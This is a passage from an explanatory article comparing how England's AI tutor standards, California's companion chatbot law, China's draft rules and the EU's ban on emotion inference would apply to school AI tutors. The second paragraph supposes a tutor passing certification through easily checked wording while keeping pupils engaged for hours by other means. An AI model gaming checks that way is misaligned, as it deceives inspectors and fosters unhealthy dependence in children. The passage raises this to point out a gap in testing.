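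Their objection is strong against the rule on "I" but much weaker against the standards as a whole. The standards also limit use and include the safeguards that Henkel's team built into the maths tutor Rori.

Wording rules are at least easy to check, because an inspector can search a tutor's replies for "I think" in seconds. To find out whether a tutor encourages pupils to form a relationship with it, the inspector would need to hold many long conversations with it. If the certification scheme's tests concentrate on what is easy to check, a tutor could pass by calling itself "this system" while using other methods to keep pupils talking for hours.

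### California, China and the European Union

Other governments have mostly regulated companion chatbots and emotion recognition, not how tutors talk. California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations.

China's internet regulator published draft measures in December 2025 on AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. The final text may differ. The EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons.

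| Rules | Would they reach an AI tutor in a school? | Main requirements relevant to social talk |
|---|---|---|
| England's standards | Yes, but they are not legally binding | No human-like framing outside role-play; monitoring of emotional engagement |
| California's law | Only if the tutor could also serve as a companion | Telling users it is AI if they could be misled; a procedure for suicidal messages; reminders to known minors every three hours |
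| China's draft | Only if the tutor imitates a person and interacts emotionally | Telling users it is AI; a reminder after two hours; no designs that aim to replace social contact or create dependence |
| EU ban | Yes, if it infers emotions from biometric data | No inferring emotions from a pupil's face or voice, apart from the exceptions |

The Californian law and the Chinese draft would probably not cover a tutor that teaches only fractions, but both might cover one that has a personality, remembers pupils' personal problems and offers to chat about them. Neither would forbid a tutor to call itself "I". Unlike the English standards, California's law lets people sue if a violation harms them.

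The timed reminders would rarely affect tutoring, because a 45-minute lesson ends long before the second hour. There is also little evidence that they work on children.

The EU ban on inferring emotions in schools only partly conflicts with the English standards, under which products should look for signs of distress in pupils' language and behaviour. The European Commission's guidelines interpret the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions and tone of voice, but not from the content of typed messages.

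A company could therefore sell a text tutor in both England and France that flags a message such as "I hate myself". If the tutor also used a microphone to infer from pupils' voices that they were bored or frustrated, the French version would probably be illegal. The ban protects pupils from having their faces and voices analysed, but it doesn't cover text, which is where the classifier errors in studies of social talk occurred.
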